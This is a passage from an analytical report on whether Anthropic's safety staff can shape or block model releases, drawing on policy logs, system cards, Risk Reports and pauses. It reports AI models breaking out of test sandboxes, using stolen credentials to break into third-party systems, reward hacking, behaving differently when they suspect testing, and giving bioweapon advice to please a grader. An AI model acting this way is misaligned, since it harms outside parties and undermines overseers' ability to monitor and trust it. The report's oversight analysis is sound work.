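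The log can also leave out a weakened commitment. In March 2025, Anthropic stopped promising to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained this in the change log inside the policy, but the summary on its update page mentioned only a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the update page did not explicitly highlight the changes to the original promise about the fourth safety level. An update to the article added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the page, did discuss them. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but only to readers who opened the policy. The change counted as a revision, so it never appeared among the lapses.

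Since February 2026, the RSP has required Anthropic to use its Risk Reports to describe noteworthy departures from the protections it had previously described, and to review decisions to deploy certain models internally between reports. Because some admissions now belong in those reports instead of the update log, an empty log is weaker evidence of compliance than it was in 2025.

### Why a clean record says so little

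A company can go a year without disclosing a violation because it committed none, because nobody noticed them, or because it kept quiet about those it found. A hypothetical company that commits one violation a year, has an 80% chance of noticing it, and publishes half of what it notices has a 60% chance of disclosing none that year. A second company commits ten violations a year, has only an 8% chance of noticing each one, and also publishes half of what it notices. Its chance of disclosing none is about 66%, slightly higher than the first company's, even though it commits ten times as many violations.

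A reader could tell the two companies apart by learning how hard each one looks for violations. It would help to know how many reports staff filed, what share were anonymous, how many the company substantiated, and what happened to the people who filed them. AIWI asks companies to publish figures of this kind.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any internal reports of violations. Its update log up to 26 May 2026 contains no count of reports or outcomes, and none has surfaced elsewhere. AIWI says that, in an RSP review with the evaluator METR, Anthropic "informally" provided information on how much staff used the reporting system. This may refer to the review by METR (2025) of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR obtained nonpublic evidence for that review in writing and in conversation. Anthropic has also committed to monitor compliance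 with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, though it could do so without publishing any figures. AIWI considered this commitment a first among leading AI developers.

The third-party review of the RSP itself could fill part of the gap. Anthropic is supposed to commission an outside body roughly once a year to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. No published review could be found, nor any statement that one had taken place. This does not establish a breach, because Anthropic did not promise to publish the review and may have a finished report that only its directors have read.

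METR's published reviews assess Anthropic's arguments rather than its procedures. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. A procedural review would check whether the right people had approved the report, whether it had gone to the board, and whether the company had investigated complaints from staff. Anthropic also holds an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it presents the certificate as validation of its risk frameworks in general, and the certificate does not replace an audit against the RSP.

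A procedural review would be most useful for the fourth and sixth claims, that safety staff have changed decisions and that they can dissent safely. A reviewer with the case files could find a complaint from a safety researcher, see whether the company changed course, and check whether the researcher still worked there a year later. Even a short public summary, with the numbers and no names, would be better evidence than anything Anthropic has disclosed about the channel.

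### How Anthropic grades its Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes much more about its progress on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of dated safety goals. The goals are not binding, as GovAI noted when the company introduced them, but Anthropic hopes that publishing them will keep the work from losing out to commercial priorities. The table tracks the goals that Anthropic first set in February 2026 and has since closed, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, and the two security projects that grew out of the first goal.

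| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's own account of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| First security project: plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Substantive parts "broadly achieved" |
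| Second security project: build a prototype to trace outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Train and test Claude against its constitution more systematically | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Match outside participants at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak result is the most convincing because Anthropic had named a standard to meet. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that worked at least as well against its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filter. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Each attempt took it a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. Anthropic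 ran and judged the comparisons itself and had not yet published the full details. Still, a team that finishes a hard research project almost three months early probably had adequate staff and computing power, so this is some evidence that safety staff have resources.

The delayed security plan is harder to interpret. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline by four and a half months so that the people involved could work on a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. If so, Anthropic put one safety project ahead of another, and the commercial side of the company may not have been involved. When it closed the goal in October, Anthropic said that it had built prototypes to measure the loss in productivity but had not focused on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work".

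Anthropic never labelled any goal "missed", though the goal about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model, came close. Anthropic retired that goal 18 days after its target date and conceded that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is a reasonable reason to drop a check if the existing reviews are good. The company had promised not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't carry them out, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it kept that promise here.

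Anthropic had already adjusted the same goal in July, calling the change a clarification. It had first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the changed version, which can be later.

These grades get some scrutiny inside the company. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the unredacted Roadmap, so the people who did the work could contradict a false claim of success. Outright invention is therefore unlikely, but generous grading is easier to get away with, because few employees would publicly dispute the word "broadly".

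The retired goal was also unusually specific about authority. Anthropic had committed to audit the alignment of significant new models, including some it used only internally. But for new internal deployments, the goal said that the RSO "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit was complete, provided the company finished the audit and sought a second approval within a reasonable time. The staff who ran these audits therefore could not normally delay internal use by withholding their results. When Anthropic retired the goal, the only part it expressly promised to keep was updating the public constitution, so it is unclear whether the second approval is still required.

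## System cards and Risk Reports

Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports are the closest it comes to explaining individual decisions. If safety staff changed the outcome of a release and the company chose to tell the public, it would most likely do so in one of these documents.

### How the two documents differ

| | System card | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | With the model's release | Every three to six months |
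| Scope | One model, or two versions of it; catastrophic risk alongside matters such as user wellbeing and political bias | Catastrophic risk only, from all deployed models and some unreleased ones |
| Authorship | Anthropic as a company | Subject-matter experts write the draft; Anthropic publishes it as a company |
| Approval | The RSP has no joint approval step for the card, though the RSO approves "relevant" release decisions | The chief executive and the RSO approve it together |
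| Readers | Anyone | Anyone can read a redacted version; at least 200 employees receive the complete one |

Anthropic sometimes also publishes a risk analysis of a single model. It had published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by 6 February 2026, and on 10 February it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, the danger from the model's own misaligned actions. Anthropic had promised that report for "shortly after the launch", so customers had the model before they could read the fuller argument that it was safe.

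The system cards also rely on the Risk Reports. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it cited the August Risk Report to support its judgement on misalignment (a model acting in ways the company did not intend). That report's coverage had ended on 15 July, ten weeks before the release. The chief executive and the RSO had to approve the report's general argument, but someone else may have decided that it still held for the new model.

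### Who decides in the newest cards

Anthropic released its newest flagship system card on 9 November 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published seven weeks earlier, summarizes the company's main judgements in a few pages. The table lists those that bear on release.

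| Judgement or choice | Anthropic's wording | Who is identified |
|---|---|---|
| The model can help make known chemical or biological weapons, but does not reach the threshold for novel ones | "we treat" | Nobody |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development | "our internal measures" | Outside testers, unnamed |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | "our overall assessment remains" | Nobody directly; Anthropic cites the August Risk Report |
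| The model will have expanded biological safeguards | "We are deploying" | Nobody |
| The filters will have a wider margin against jailbreaks for now | "we have opted" | Nobody |

None of these passages names a person, position or team. The sentence that comes closest to describing a release decision is about which safeguards to use, and it treats the release as settled. The word "we" would be accurate whether the testers agreed with the release or were overruled.

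The wider margin against jailbreaks is the most interesting entry because it probably made the product worse for some customers. Anthropic accepted it while still working to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block by mistake. Somebody put safety ahead of convenience, but the wording doesn't show whether safeguards staff insisted on the margin or had wanted a wider one.

Unfavourable test results also don't show outsiders whether safety staff objected to a release. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. It ran these tests without the extra protections it adds in its products. A safety researcher could reasonably have accepted the lower figure because of those protections, or asked for more training before launch. Anthropic published the figure and released the model, which could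 have happened in either case.

There is better evidence that test results affect how much Anthropic restricts a model. According to the same summaries, the safeguards for Opus 5.5 also limit legitimate biology research that someone could misuse. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower safeguards because Anthropic judged them much less capable than Opus 5.5 at the work needed to develop new weapons. The people who ran those tests therefore influenced what customers could do with each model. But they worked within a scheme the company had already accepted, and the summaries contain no sign that anyone resisted the result.

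An earlier card was more informative about roles. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* summarizes the process that Anthropic described for that model in February 2026. A team called Takeoff Intel tested for specific capabilities, and the Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, criticized the findings. The RSO then received the result. Third parties also contributed, and Dario Amodei then decided "whatever he wants". That phrase is Mowshowitz's own and may overstate the chief executive's freedom, since the RSO also has approval duties. Both safety teams had identifiable jobs in the process, but neither job was to approve the release.

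### Mythos 5.2

For the November release, Anthropic again assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR had tested the underlying model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), where they could solve most tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

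A fall that steep suggests someone with influence over training made this behaviour a priority. The fall followed real incidents, disclosed in July and August, in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic conceded that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Either way, the figures are evidence of influence over how Anthropic trains a model, but not of the power to stop its release.

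The testers may also have had more time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company had tested these models for longer and with more kinds of evaluation. She presented this as the company's response to the idea of pacing AI development, which Amodei had championed in September. The extra time supports the claim that safety staff have resources, but it may have come from the chief executive's plans rather than their demands.

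Anthropic's most disputed judgement in the card was that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his section on it "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic's judgement covered only that model, so it is compatible with the determination the company announced to investors the next day. But that determination matters more for the company's future obligations, and anyone who relied only on the card would have missed it.

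### What Anthropic admitted in August

In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said the incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic was three months away from selling shares and had commercial reasons to keep the lower rating, so the change is modest evidence that bad news can change its published conclusions.

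The higher rating's effect on releases is harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records their release on 1 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 over the next ten weeks. The rating may have led to stronger safeguards, but it didn't prevent these releases.

The most damaging disclosure was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes the failure to a setting meant only for Anthropic's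 employees. The setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the monitoring systems.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely, and Anthropic reported no clear malicious use. It also admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist.

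This bears directly on whether safety staff have access to information. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the filters on them were still off. If it followed its procedure, everyone who drafted, criticized and approved the report did so without knowing about the gap, and an approval right does little good when its holders and their advisers are missing the same fact.

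The disclosure is also a reason to take the rest of the report more seriously. Mowshowitz admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He ended with a moderately positive view, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Nobody can test that assumption from the published text, but a company that wanted only to look competent would probably have left out the eleven months.

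### Decisions about internal use

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public, but its employees may already have used the model for months. In the August report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, the decision to let employees and automated systems use a new model is more important than the public launch, and the system card comes too late to influence that earlier decision.

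The Risk Report partly fills this gap because it covers some unreleased models. The August edition discusses Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. That does not show that Anthropic cancelled a release because safety staff objected, since companies train many models that they never sell.

Anthropic devotes about one page of a 186-page document to its review process before internal deployment. That page confirms that the review exists, but to have authority, the reviewers would also need the power to keep a model out of use until they finished. The roadmap goal on alignment audits suggests they lacked that power, since it let the RSO allow temporary use before an audit was finished.

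### Redactions and the criticism that Anthropic printed

Anthropic says it removes text from its public risk documents if the text might help someone misuse a model, or if it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that its Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly could see the redacted text. It promised to ask every reviewer, internal or external, whether the redactions were appropriate.

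This lets a safety team read the full text and invites it to object, but the team does not make the final decision on what the public sees. Some redactions also leave outsiders unable to judge what they are missing. In the first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including its title in the contents list. At least one outside body has seen more than the public, since METR had the internal version when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

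The August report also includes criticism from an unusual reviewer, Anthropic's own model Mythos 5. The company gave the model access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the report was. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, Mythos 5 called the report mostly candid but identified three problems:

- one section was more reassuring than the full record justified;
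- a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly;
- the most informative incident was missing altogether, which left the public record poorer.

Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This shows that the company left out at least one important incident from the report and knew it when it published. It is much weaker evidence about staff, because a model has no career at the company to protect, and Anthropic both trained the model and chose what to show it. Anthropic has also published a critical review by a named employee, which is a better test of whether people can dissent safely.

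### The Stress-Testing team's review of the 2025 pilot

On 28 October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts to control them or cause other serious harm on their own initiative. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the main text and concluded that the risk from the models deployed that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a separate internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed the report independently.

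The authors are named, unlike in most of the company's risk documents, so an outsider can see who made the argument and that different people had the job of criticizing it. If Anthropic had misrepresented the reviewers' position, Ziegler or Hubinger could have said so, and their reputations as researchers gave them a reason to. The pilot therefore confirms that an internal channel for criticism existed and that the critics had access to the full report, including all the text that Anthropic redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025).

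The review provides almost no evidence that the team has a veto. Anthropic asked for it "as a pilot of a potential future accountability process", and the models were already on the market. The company had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would have made such a report necessary, so no decision under the RSP depended on the result. Publishing internal criticism is easier when a launch doesn't depend on it. To test the team's authority, an outsider would need a review from before a release that raised an objection, and a record of what the company did next.

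The current RSP does not require Anthropic to continue the pilot, either by having the Stress-Testing team write a review of each Risk Report or by publishing internal comments on it. The contents list for the misalignment chapter of the August 2026 report includes a section for Claude's review but none with the Stress-Testing team's name in its title. The team may well have commented on the draft, but if so, its views would have gone to the directors and not to the public.

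### Sixteen employees and a capability threshold

Anthropic has also used its staff's opinions as evidence about what its models can do. In February 2026 it had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests of autonomous ability no longer helped, because the models were scoring near the maximum. It therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and concluded that the model could not easily do that work.

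A survey like this lets employees influence an official determination, since a majority who answered "yes" would have been difficult to ignore. But the company chose whom to survey, what to ask and how much weight to give the answers. It asked respondents for evidence, not for their consent to the determination, and they may not have been safety staff.

METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. METR recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers and different framing of the questions. Finer grading would have been especially useful for this model. In Mowshowitz's reading of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic thought the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job if it had the right scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A respondent who believed that could honestly have answered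 a yes-or-no question either way.

The sample size alone limits what the survey can establish. Suppose Anthropic had picked 16 people at random from a large staff and all of them had answered no. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still think the answer was yes (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). With 15 answers, the limit is about 18%, so the miscounted answer would make little difference to the statistics, but it is a careless mistake in evidence that the argument relied on so heavily. If the sample was not random, the share could be higher than these limits.

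Anthropic had already conceded that judgements of this kind were too subjective, which is why it had promised the sabotage reports. The assessors' doubts seem to have led the company to publish an additional report after launch, but the February Risk Report still depended on the survey for its conclusion about automated research.

### Selection and timing

Anthropic chooses which tests, incidents and objections to describe in a system card, and it publishes the card after deciding to release the model. The card could omit an argument that delayed the launch by a week, or a change made during training, and still contain no false statements. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In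 this case a safety concern changed an outcome, but the article doesn't identify who raised the concern or who gave the order.

The late timing also affects outside reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without major incidents, but this evidence did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

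Anthropic may not publish a card for a model it holds back, so the published cards may leave out the cases in which a veto was most likely. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic published its card in April 2026 while giving only selected organizations access to the model. Anthropic wrote in the card that its decision against a general release did not stem from the RSP's requirements. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of the company's leaders, and it does not show that anyone used a formal power to refuse release.

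### Whether internal readers keep the company honest

The best reason to trust these documents is that many employees can check them. Everyone at the company can read the system cards, and at least 200 people receive the complete Risk Report. If Anthropic invented a test result, the staff who ran the test would notice, and one of them might tell a director, a regulator or a journalist.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how many readers would recognize the falsehood. Suppose that each employee who recognizes it has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If all 200 recognize it, there is about an 87% chance that at least one exposes it. If only the five people who attended the relevant meeting recognize it, the chance is about 5%. Many employees would recognize a false claim about a widely used model, but very few might know that the head of a safety team had privately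 asked for a delay.

Anthropic corrects errors quickly. In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company admitted that it had misreported which data from a reasoning test it had used in training. Four days after first correcting its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, it changed one benchmark score by a tenth of a percentage point and added the word "frontier" to its description of an earlier promise to match the original. Someone is clearly reading the cards carefully, but Anthropic doesn't say who found the mistakes.

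A reader could check all of these errors against a record. Internal circulation protects much less against omissions and vague wording. A researcher who argued against a release and lost could read "our overall assessment remains that the risk is low" and find nothing to correct, because the company did reach that assessment.

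## Decisions that cost the company time, money or staff

Any company can write that safety shaped a release, whether or not it did. But a company whose leaders ignore safety concerns has less reason to give up revenue or research time. Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week an AI developer holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A costly delay is therefore better evidence that leaders heed safety concerns than a statement that the company would delay if necessary.

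For each decision, an outsider needs to know how much time, money or staff the company gave up, who is on record as having asked for the decision, and what else could explain it, because the loss alone does not show that safety staff had any part in it.

Whether a decision is costly also depends on the company's size. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a new model would raise revenue by a hypothetical tenth, a month's delay would postpone about $370 million in revenue. Anthropic could afford several such delays, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures thezvi took from the prospectus. Losing customers permanently to a rival could cost it much more.

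### The security effort of spring 2026

The case most clearly linked to a team below the executives began in early April 2026. Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, or from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

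The 150 engineers equal about 3% of the workforce at the end of September, and probably a larger share of the workforce in April. Anthropic did not estimate the revenue it lost, but a software company that stops most work on new features for weeks gives up improvements its customers would notice.

This is the only 2026 case in which Anthropic credits a team with directing the decision. "Directed" is ambiguous, though. The security team may have persuaded other departments to drop their plans, or it may have managed a project that the executives had already ordered. Anthropic does not mention anyone who resisted, so the episode may not have tested the team's power against opposition.

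The security team also only partly fits the definition of safety staff, because it protects the company against thieves as well as against its own models. Mythos had made Anthropic a more attractive target for well-resourced attackers. Among other changes, the effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would still have commercial reasons to protect both from theft.

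The timing makes the evidence somewhat stronger. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as a new step after the summer's security incidents, but Anthropic dates most of this work to before July. The company had therefore moved the engineers before it faced any public embarrassment over those incidents. However, it overlooked the test environments run by outside partners, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

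Anthropic also delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported this from the prospectus, in which the company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. This is probably the delay that Amodei put at six weeks or more. The prospectus is good evidence that the delay happened, but NDTV does not identify anyone who asked for it, and here too the company was protecting its most valuable property.

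### A month without changes to training environments

Safety and quality staff seem to have had more direct control over the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models. Each reinforcement learning environment combines a task with a way of scoring the model's attempt, and a badly built one rewards cheating. In February, this problem led Anthropic to undo three days of training on Mythos Preview and return to a version from before the model had picked up two habits. It had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had learned to add many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty.

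By spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system around them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and each of these needed repairs and a new certificate before it could be used in training again.

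The certificate is an approval requirement, and it appears to apply at a lower level of the company than any in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the people who issue it are safety staff, they can keep a colleague's work out of a training run, but Anthropic does not say who they are. The requirement covers what goes into a model, so it gives nobody a veto over the finished product. It is also unclear how much the company lost through the freeze. It stopped changes to the environments, but training may have continued. The company also had a commercial motive, since customers do not want a model that fakes its results.

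Anthropic found that its controls sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. In an experiment, the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Dismissing such a warning may therefore be a serious safety decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team could have overruled it.

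### The pauses after the July incidents

Anthropic's best-known pauses came after its models had entered other organizations' computer systems. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, the company began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It found that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. In one incident that NDTV describes, an early version of a model that could not complete its task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system and then accessed someone's personal data. The sessions with live access lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

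Anthropic then paused three kinds of work. It gave no start date for the pause in external cyber evaluations, but the pause was a response to what the review found, so it can hardly have begun before 23 July. Anthropic did publish the status of the pause on 31 August.

| Work on pre-release models | Length of the pause | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Not stated | Resumed under new rules on isolation, scope and live monitoring |
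| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations | "Briefly" | Resumed, with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed; some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier |

The training pause has the clearest commercial cost of these decisions because it slowed the improvement of models that Anthropic meant to sell. Halting an evaluation is less clearly a sacrifice, because it would delay a product only if the launch had to wait for the results, and outsiders learn less about the model in the meantime. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced that testing had resumed, and did not say whether the pauses had changed the release date.

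Anthropic uses "we" for all these decisions and names no person or team that asked for them. The company also faced questions from members of Congress and possible legal claims, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Almost any company in that position would have paused, even if its safety staff had no power.

Safety staff seem to have lacked the information they needed to try to stop the tests earlier. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for the rest it had generally run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Casar's office saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents conceded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour,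 including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Safety staff may therefore have had more authority than they could use, because they did not know there was anything to object to.

### Restricted and suspended models

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and so gave up general sales of its most capable model. Particle News reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic offered restricted access to European governments and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a programme called Project Glasswing. Staff who tested the model's hacking skills presumably supplied much of the evidence for restricting it. But Anthropic didn't attribute the decision to any team and said that its scaling policy had not required it. Amodei has counted the model's delay among his own costly choices. The company may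 also have wanted to avoid blame for attacks by its customers, or to build good relations with governments.

The US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though from outside it looks similar to the company's own decisions. On 12 June officials sent Anthropic an export control directive that required it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not comply selectively, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, a summary of its statement by the software company Appwrite. The government had not published its full technical reasons. Access returned on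 1 July, after about 18 days.

The suspension must have been expensive, since Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier, but it is not evidence that safety staff can stop a product. It may even have hindered their work, because the order also covered any foreign nationals on the safety teams.

Earlier the same week, Anthropic had withdrawn hidden limits that it had itself placed on Claude Fable 5's capabilities. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it did so after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". If safety staff had wanted the hidden limits, they lost to outside critics within days. But they could equally have opposed the secrecy, in which case the reversal would count in their favour.

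An older case connects test results to a restriction more directly. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, meant to stop people from using the model to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did so as a precaution, before determining that the model needed them, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*. Obsolete reported that the company's evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, launched the same day, did not get the stricter protections.

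Anthropic restricted Opus 4 without requiring its evaluators to prove that the model was dangerous. A written policy tied protections to capabilities, which probably gave the evaluators' doubts more weight than a private warning would have had. The protections took effect at launch, and there is no sign that they delayed it, so the visible cost was that of building and running them. The official who spoke publicly about the danger was Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer and a founder.

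### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public sacrifice came from refusing to loosen restrictions for the US military. In late February 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he did this because Dario Amodei refused to remove safeguards from the company's model, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic sued, but by June a judge had let the blacklisting go ahead, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

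This is a better test than the July pauses of whether the company will accept losses for its principles. Amodei could have avoided the blacklisting by agreeing to the government's terms, but he chose not to. SAN suggests that the ban might attract some investors while putting off others, and a reputation for firmness may help with recruiting. Still, it would be strange for a company to start a dispute with the Defense Department mainly for publicity.

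But the person on record as refusing is Amodei, the chief executive. Staff may have written the restrictions or made it hard for him to back down, perhaps by making clear that they would leave if he did, but SAN's account does not mention them. The dispute was also between the company and a customer, so if Amodei and his safety staff agreed, an outsider can't learn from it what happens when they disagree. The refusal should lead an outsider to raise their estimate of how cautious Amodei is. The more cautious he is, the weaker later costly decisions are as evidence of staff authority, for the reason given in the worked example at the start.

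### Times when work continued

Anthropic has also gone ahead despite a known concern or an unfinished safeguard. Its release of Opus 4 is an example of this as well as of precaution. Anthropic released the model without first defining detailed warning tests for the fourth safety level, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Anthropic also said that it had ruled out the need for level-four protections on this model. That may have been correct, but any staff who thought the company should wait for the tests could no longer point to a rule that required it.

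The biological weapons filters were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms, but nobody appears to have decided to accept that risk. The lapse is therefore better evidence of poor oversight than of powerless staff.

The training environments are a better example of work continuing under strain. Anthropic knew by spring 2026 that it was creating them faster than it could check them, but the freeze came only after a backlog had built up. Anthropic thinks some of the flawed environments it missed may have contributed to the summer's incidents. A safety team with a firm veto would probably have slowed production before the checks fell behind, unless it had also misjudged the danger.

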